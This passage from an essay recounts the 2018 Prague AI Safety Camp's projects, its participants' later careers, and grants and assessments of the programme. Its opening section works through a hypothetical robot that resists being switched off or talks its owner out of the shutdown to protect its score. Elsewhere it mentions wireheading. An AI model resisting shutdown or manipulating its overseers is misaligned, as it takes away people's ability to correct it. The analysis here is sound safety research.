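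In a blog post, the team proposed giving an agent several goals, with steeply diminishing returns on each, and requiring it to meet all of them. As an illustration, suppose a robot has six hours to divide between the kitchen and the garden. The first hour on either job earns 50 points, and each further hour on the same job earns half as much as the one before.

| Hours in kitchen and garden | Total score | Lower of the two scores |
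|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 98.4 | 0 |
| 5 and 1 | 146.9 | 50 |
| 4 and 2 | 168.8 | 75 |
| 3 and 3 | 175 | 87.5 |

An even split gives a higher total score, and its lead is larger if only the lower of the two scores counts, which is one way to require that both goals be met. If returns were constant, the robot would spend all six hours on whichever job had the slightly higher return.

This gives some protection against Goodhart's law. A sixth hour in the kitchen adds only 1.6 points, so the robot has little reason to keep scrubbing until the paint comes off. But it would still carry on if it had nothing else to do. Balance also does not help if the scores measure the wrong things from the start.

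The team hoped that the same design would lead towards corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. The example suggests that it helps only a little, because diminishing returns weaken the robot's incentive to resist but do not remove it. Suppose the owner wants to switch the robot off after two hours on each job, when it has 150 points. Preventing this would bring it to 175, a gain of a sixth. With constant returns, finishing the last two hours would raise its score by half. A robot switched off before it started work would lose all the points it could have earned.

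Accepting the switch could be one of the goals, worth 100 points for complying and nothing for resisting. After four hours the robot would comply, because complying would earn 250 points and resisting 175. Before it had started, it would resist, because complying would earn 100 and resisting 175. If only the lowest score counted, both choices would earn zero before the robot had started, and it would be indifferent. It could also do better than either choice by talking the owner out of pressing the switch, which would leave all three scores high. The extra goal makes the robot accept correction in some of these cases, but it has to outweigh the others.

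An experiment could have tested this more directly. The DeepMind (2017) gridworlds include an off-switch environment, designed to show whether an agent learns to avoid interruption. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, the alignment researcher Max Harms proposed nearly the opposite design, in which corrigibility is an AI system's only target, so it has no other goal to compete with. It is unclear how much of the camp team's post existed by the end of the retreat.

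### Saliency maps for game-playing agents

Zera Alexander, Andrew Schreiber and Fabian Steuer worked on feature visualisation for deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the agent's actions. Rising scores show that such an agent is improving, but not how, so the team turned to saliency maps. One way to make such a map is to blur a small patch of the image, measure how much the network's output changes, and repeat across the whole image. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues had used saliency maps in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2018) to study what strong agents attend to and whether they make decisions for the right reasons.

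*Agent*, by Schreiber and Steuer, is a plugin that adds these maps to TensorBoard, a popular dashboard for following a model's training. The developers thought researchers were neglecting the subject partly because the tools were awkward to use. One impressive program required Windows 10 and a particular version of the programming language Lua.

Their demonstration uses Enduro, an Atari game in which the player has to overtake cars without hitting them. They compared a model trained for 3,000 episodes with one trained for ten, over 20 frames of play. The map for the well-trained model concentrated on the other cars, especially just before overtaking, while the map for the barely trained model moved around the screen. If the well-trained model had ignored the cars, this would have been a warning that it had learned a trick that might fail elsewhere.

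The reassuring result is harder to interpret. The map measures changes in the reward that the model expects, and a car could affect that estimate without affecting how the agent steers. Even if the car did affect the steering, the map would not show whether the agent was avoiding it or using it as a cue for something else. A better test is to change the game, for instance by moving a car, and see whether the agent behaves as the map suggests. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* tested three types of saliency map this way in Atari games, and concluded that such maps are best treated as a way to explore an agent's behaviour rather than explain it. They can suggest what to test next.

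Saliency maps were working by the end of the retreat, judging by the team hug that one survey respondent described. The developers updated the live demonstration on 26 November 2018 and aimed to finish a first version by 1 December. That version was to include a second technique, t-SNE, which places similar moments of play close together on a flat map. The project page still describes the tool as "built for demonstration purposes" and its setup instructions as a work in progress.

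### How governments make policy

Of the eight projects, only Brandon Perry and Risto Uuk's was mainly about politics. In *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (2019), they argued that researchers had proposed many policies for reducing the risks of advanced AI, from research funding to a complete ban, but had paid little attention to how governments adopt and carry out policies. A good proposal may never reach the agenda, or the legislature may alter it so much that it works against its original aim. They wanted a new subfield, AI policymaking strategy, to study this.

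Their model divides policymaking into five stages: setting the agenda, formulating a policy, adopting it, implementing it and evaluating it. For the early stages they used an existing theory, the multiple streams framework, in which a proposal gets onto the agenda when a problem that people care about, a workable solution and a favourable political mood come together. Such a "policy window" may close quickly. Bill Clinton made healthcare reform a priority in the 1992 US presidential campaign, but the window closed when his administration failed to pass its bill.

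Timing therefore matters as much as the quality of the proposal. Perry and Uuk asked how many windows there will be to address any AI risks that need government action before it is too late. They recommended watching for events that draw public attention, such as the Go champion Lee Sedol's defeat by the AI program AlphaGo, which had a particularly strong effect in China.

In this theory, policy entrepreneurs also have to use the policy window. They may be officials, advocates or interest groups, and they need access to decision-makers, who have little time and often no settled view. Perry and Uuk suggested that people worried about extreme risks could gain this access by first working on nearer-term AI issues. They would also need allies, but coalitions form around deep beliefs, such as whether liberty matters more than equality. These beliefs rarely change, though views about procedure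 are much easier to shift.

The type of policy affects who fights over it. A basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI would redistribute wealth, so it would probably divide the whole country. Safety standards for AI would mostly concern regulators, experts and companies. This is probably the paper's most practical point, because it gives advocates a reason to compare proposals by their likely opponents as well as their benefits.

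The paper describes policy entrepreneurs as manipulating decision-makers through emotion and framing, and suggests that advocates may have to accept such methods. One of its examples is the campaign against autonomous weapons, which got far more attention after it began calling armed quadcopters "slaughterbots". The paper raises the question of the long-term effect without answering it, and says little about whether advocates should manipulate anyone at all.

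*AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* is a conceptual paper, with no new data and no detailed case study of an AI policy. One reviewer noted in the published reviews that it relied mainly on existing papers and books. Perry and Uuk acknowledged that scholars have heavily criticised the division of policymaking into stages, partly because it does not explain what causes one stage to lead to the next. They also left out international agreements, a large omission given that one of their main worries was an arms race. Policy windows are also a weak guide to action because they are much easier to recognise afterwards than to predict. The paper ends with nearly forty questions for future research. Some of its themes have since become ordinary career advice. For example, 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* warns that policy windows open and close quickly and that implementation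 is often a bigger obstacle than a lack of good ideas.

Perry and Uuk submitted the paper in April 2019, six months after the retreat, and a journal published it that May. Most of its web references have access dates between December 2018 and March 2019, so they probably wrote much of it after the camp. They thanked the camp's organisers and participants for comments, and credited Sabrina Kavanagh, from the team on preference types, with the idea that studying the policy process could inspire new ideas in AI governance.

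## What became of the work, the participants and the programme

The Prague idea that lasted longest was probably giving an agent several goals with diminishing returns. Roland Pihlakas returned to it at the fifth camp, where he, Robert Klassert and Ben Smith reviewed why reinforcement learning with several objectives could matter for safety. The work later led to a paper on "soft maximin" in *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*. Judging the kitchen-and-garden robot by the lower of its two scores is a strict maximin rule. A soft version gives most weight to whichever goal is doing worst but also counts the others.

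Teams at later camps took up other subjects from Prague without continuing the original projects. At the third camp, Fabian Steuer, from the saliency-map team, joined a team studying attention in game-playing agents. His Prague team had applied for an EA Grant and reached the third and final round, but did not receive one. At the eighth camp, a team reviewing the neuroscience of values wrote about the difference between wanting and liking, though it is unclear whether the team drew on the Prague post about preference types.

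The organisers still count both Prague papers, on spiky corruption and on policymaking, among the programme's main publications. AI Safety Camp included them in a list of seven papers in a fundraiser in early 2025, along with the later paper on soft maximin. The list does not show how much other researchers used the papers. The organisers recorded one citation of the policymaking paper, by a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A paper from the fifth camp was a clearer success. It was about agents that keep their skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal, and it appeared at ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

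The same fundraiser lists $1.4 million in grants to projects that began at the camps. None of it went directly to a Prague project, although Pihlakas's fifth-camp team received $46,000. This is weak evidence against the Prague camp, because most teams from every camp got nothing and two projects from the seventh and eighth camps received about two-thirds of the total.

### Where the participants went

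Steuer and David Lindner from the Prague camp also attended the third, where Lindner worked on debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. A "Sayan" on another team there was probably Sayan Sarkar, from the IRL Benchmark team in Prague. The third-camp team wrote about wireheading, in which an agent interferes with its own reward, and presented a poster at the same 2019 workshop as the Prague paper on corrupt rewards.

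Several participants later had prominent careers in AI:

- Lindner became a safety researcher at Google DeepMind.
- Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, at the nonprofit FAR AI.
- Risto Uuk went to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, to work on European AI policy.
- Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak worked together in the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, which Kulveit led.
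- Johannes Heidecke led safety systems at OpenAI.
- Anton Osika co-founded Lovable, a Swedish company whose software builds apps from plain-language descriptions.

Mikhail Yagudin, from the team on games, became a director of the research consultancy Arb Research. In spring 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund recommended giving him $28,000 to hand out copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction novel popular in the AI safety community, to winners of mathematical olympiads. A private donor funded the project before the fund's parent organisation had decided on the grant.

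This is an impressive list for a camp of 26 people, but it is weak evidence that the camp led to their later work. Linda Linsefors and Nandi Schoots had helped to found the programme, Kulveit was already running the Czech association, and Heidecke was organising the camp. The others were already interested enough to apply and give up several weeks. The list also leaves out anyone whose later work is hard to find, so it may make the group look more successful than it was.

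A fair test would compare the participants with similar people who applied and did not get in, but there may have been very few of them. A commenter on Arb Research's study of the programme recalled that about 80% of applicants were admitted in 2018, and thought this was because only serious people applied then. That figure fits the Gran Canaria camp but may not be right for Prague.

Which of these careers count in the camp's favour is also debatable. In the 2025 fundraiser the organisers called jobs at OpenAI harmful on balance, and said they were seriously concerned about jobs at the other companies trying to build human-level AI. Remmelt Ellen gave alumni's work at OpenAI and DeepMind as a possible reason not to donate. By that standard, two of the most visible careers to come out of Prague count against the camp.

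### Two grants from an uncertain funder

The Long-Term Future Fund gave Heidecke $25,000 for the third camp, near Madrid in April 2019. Oliver Habryka had heard broadly good things from past participants. He also liked that the camp was in Europe, where newcomers had few other chances to work on alignment. But this was also a risk, because the camp might become the centre of European alignment work without being good enough for that role. He was not sure he had seen any significant results from the earlier camps, though he thought he might have missed them. Nicole Ross of EA Grants worried that unusually talented participants might find the others weak and form a low opinion of the field.

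A second grant, of $41,000, followed that August for the fourth camp. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report, Habryka was less certain about it than about any other grant he recommended in that round. He had little evidence about how the last two camps had gone and generally expected little from work of this kind. He worried most that participants got too little feedback from experienced researchers.

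Habryka thought it a very good sign that everyone at the Prague camp had produced something, such as a paper or a code repository. But he saw no sign that any alignment researcher had commented on the results, perhaps because a repository takes so long to study. Both points are slightly overstated, since Kulveit's essay probably owed little to the retreat and Alexey Turchin's article drew a reply from someone who had written a rival plan. Habryka's criticism seems right for the software projects.

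After approving the grant, he learned that some of the feedback he had relied on was about the Human-aligned AI Summer School. He had also meant to talk to the organisers before renewing the first grant, but had not found the time. He wrote that he would not fund another camp without looking into it much more closely.

The two grants paid for the third and fourth camps, which Ellen later called the weakest. Ellen was burned out during the third, which the organisers held in several rooms of a Spanish hotel, and the pandemic forced them to move the fourth online at short notice.

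Charlie Steiner, an independent alignment researcher, did not share Habryka's view of mentoring. He interviewed participants and mentors for *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022) and was surprised by how little the participants had valued their mentors. Most mentors gave occasional advice and proofread the final report, while the team made the decisions. Participants cared more about finding out whether research suited them and having something to show future employers. Steiner estimated that the research itself made up only about 15% of the camp's value. But people who had only light mentoring could not easily judge how much more of it would have helped, and several Prague respondents had wanted more guidance.

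### Online, with the topics chosen first

The programme stayed mostly online after the fourth camp. The organisers dropped the step that the Prague participants had liked least. From the sixth camp, experienced mentors proposed the topics and participants applied to work on them. More recently, anyone with some research experience and a good enough plan has been able to apply as a project lead. Leads choose their team members and work alongside them.

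This should mean fewer teams without a clear question. Steiner was unsure whether better topics would make up for any loss of commitment among people working on someone else's idea. An organiser replied that in the first online camp to try it, at least half the teams explored something different from what their mentor had planned, and mentors' opinions were mixed.

### Arb Research's count of new researchers

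In their 2019 grant application, the organisers planned a larger survey of past participants for later that year. One of the organisers has since said that they had too few staff for a proper follow-up study. They eventually commissioned one from Arb. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024) tries to estimate how many people became AI safety researchers because of the camps.

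They used a survey of participants from every camp, which 24 people answered, about a tenth of the total, and the publication history of 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. They looked for people who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had done so since, not counting their camp project or any follow-up to it.

| Who might be a new researcher | People | Share |
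|---|---|---|
| First publication came after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| The same, leaving out people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Called the camp pivotal in the survey | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same, if it was pivotal for nobody who didn't reply | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

Sam Holton, who carried out the study, trusted the 7.9% most and settled on a range of 5–10%. With 100 participants and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, each new researcher would cost $6,000 to $60,000. The summary gives the middle of this range, $12,000–30,000, and compares it with about $53,000 for a year's training grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Holton had expected to find almost nobody whose career the camp had changed, but found several clear examples.

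The study provides little evidence about Prague because its publication search left out Prague participants, though they could answer the survey. Holton chose the later camps because they were all online and had a more consistent format. A rate of 5–10% would mean one to three new researchers among Prague's 26 people, but the true figure could easily be higher or lower. AI safety was more obscure in 2018, so people who applied then were probably already more committed and needed the camp less. On the other hand, one former participant thought the main benefit was encouragement to see oneself as a researcher, and guessed that this worked twenty times better in person.

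The estimate has problems even for the later camps. It counts someone as a new researcher after a single publication, regardless of the work's quality. It has no comparison group, and some of the eight might have entered the field anyway. The cost figures include only the organisers' spending, although their 2019 application named the time of participants, organisers and advisers as the main cost.

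The study also had a conflict of interest, which Arb disclosed. The organisers paid for the study and commented on it before publication, and both of Arb's directors, including Yagudin, had attended early camps. Holton had no such connection and worked independently, but a strongly negative report would still have been awkward to publish.

### The argument over the later camps

The day after the assessment came out, Remmelt and Linsefors announced in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024) that they were running the ninth camp without any funding and could not do so again. That camp had 130 participants and 26 projects.

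The researcher Thomas Kwa replied that funders may have had good reasons to refuse. Kwa argued that the best newcomers now went to MATS, a more prestigious programme that pairs them with established researchers. Only two papers from the camps dated from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and one at a conference workshop. Kwa also disliked Arb's method of counting researchers, because a few people produce most of the valuable research. Finally, Kwa questioned Ellen's judgement of what good research looks like.

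Linsefors answered that MATS cannot take everyone worth training. The camp deliberately sets a lower bar, and some of its participants go on to MATS. She thought most of the camp's value lay in what people learned, which a list of its papers would not show. A former participant writing as "Laplace", who had given the programme €5,000, pointed out that it had listed only eight papers since 2018, so the rate had hardly dropped.

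The Prague camp's record supports Laplace on this point. It also produced one journal article and one workshop paper, yet Kwa accepted that the camps "used to be good". If so, the number of papers cannot show that the later camps were worse, or that they were good. The defenders relied mainly on grateful former participants, who are the most likely to speak up.

Habryka objected more specifically to the project leads, who he thought had become markedly worse after 2021, though he still felt good about the fund's past grants to the camps. He judged the projects one by one and considered funding only the few teams he found promising, then recommended against funding the programme. The main disagreement was therefore over the choice of leads. Linsefors accepted any project with a reasonable plan and a plausible account of how it could help, because she thought the solution to alignment might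 be something nobody had thought of yet.

Donors rescued the programme. Its tenth camp, in early 2025, attracted 405 applications for 32 projects. The eleventh ran online from January to April 2026 with 27 projects, according to an events listing, Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*. Participants worked about ten hours a week. The projects AI Safety Camp lists range from monitoring AI models for dangerous behaviour to designing a market in permits for large training runs. They also include campaigns to pause or ban advanced AI, a type of project that at least one donor was reluctant to support.

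For the twelfth camp, AI Safety Camp asked for up to $126,000 to cover salaries and basic project costs, about ten times what the Gran Canaria camp had cost. Another $54,000 would let the organisers plan further ahead and hire one more person. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match up to $90,000 in donations made by the end of March 2026. In January the appeal's page on the crowdfunding site Manifund showed no money raised. It is unclear whether a twelfth camp will take place. Applications for the eleventh closed in November 2025, so a camp starting in January 2027 would normally have recruited its teams by now.
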